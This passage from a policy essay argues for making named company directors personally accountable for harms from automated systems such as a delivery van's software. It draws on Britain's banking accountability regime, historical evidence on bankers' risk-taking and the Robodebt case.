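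The regulator blamed Abarca for accepting the supplier's word, which he could have questioned, but not for every fault in the software, since he could not have found them all. A similar duty would suit the companies behind the delivery van. One director at the developer would answer for how it tests updates, and one at the delivery company for how it maintains sensors. A director who had taken reasonable steps would have to give an explanation but would not be fined, and Tomas would still get his money.

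Some evidence suggests that personal duties change conduct. In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's banking regulator, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Better evidence comes from New England in the 1860s and 1870s, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after the change. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sridhar found that banks run by men who married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed. A banker taking financial risks is in a different position from an engineer deciding on a software update, but both weigh a gain for the company against harm that mostly falls on others.

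Personal duties can also go wrong. Managers may spend their time documenting that they were careful, or a company may give the title to someone who lacks the power to stop a launch, making that person a moral crumple zone. Regulators have penalised few people under the British regime, so it is hard to tell how much managers fear it. Its power to fine managers after they leave seems well worth copying in public services. Abarca was fined despite having left TSB, whereas leaving the public service protected the two department heads in the Robodebt case.
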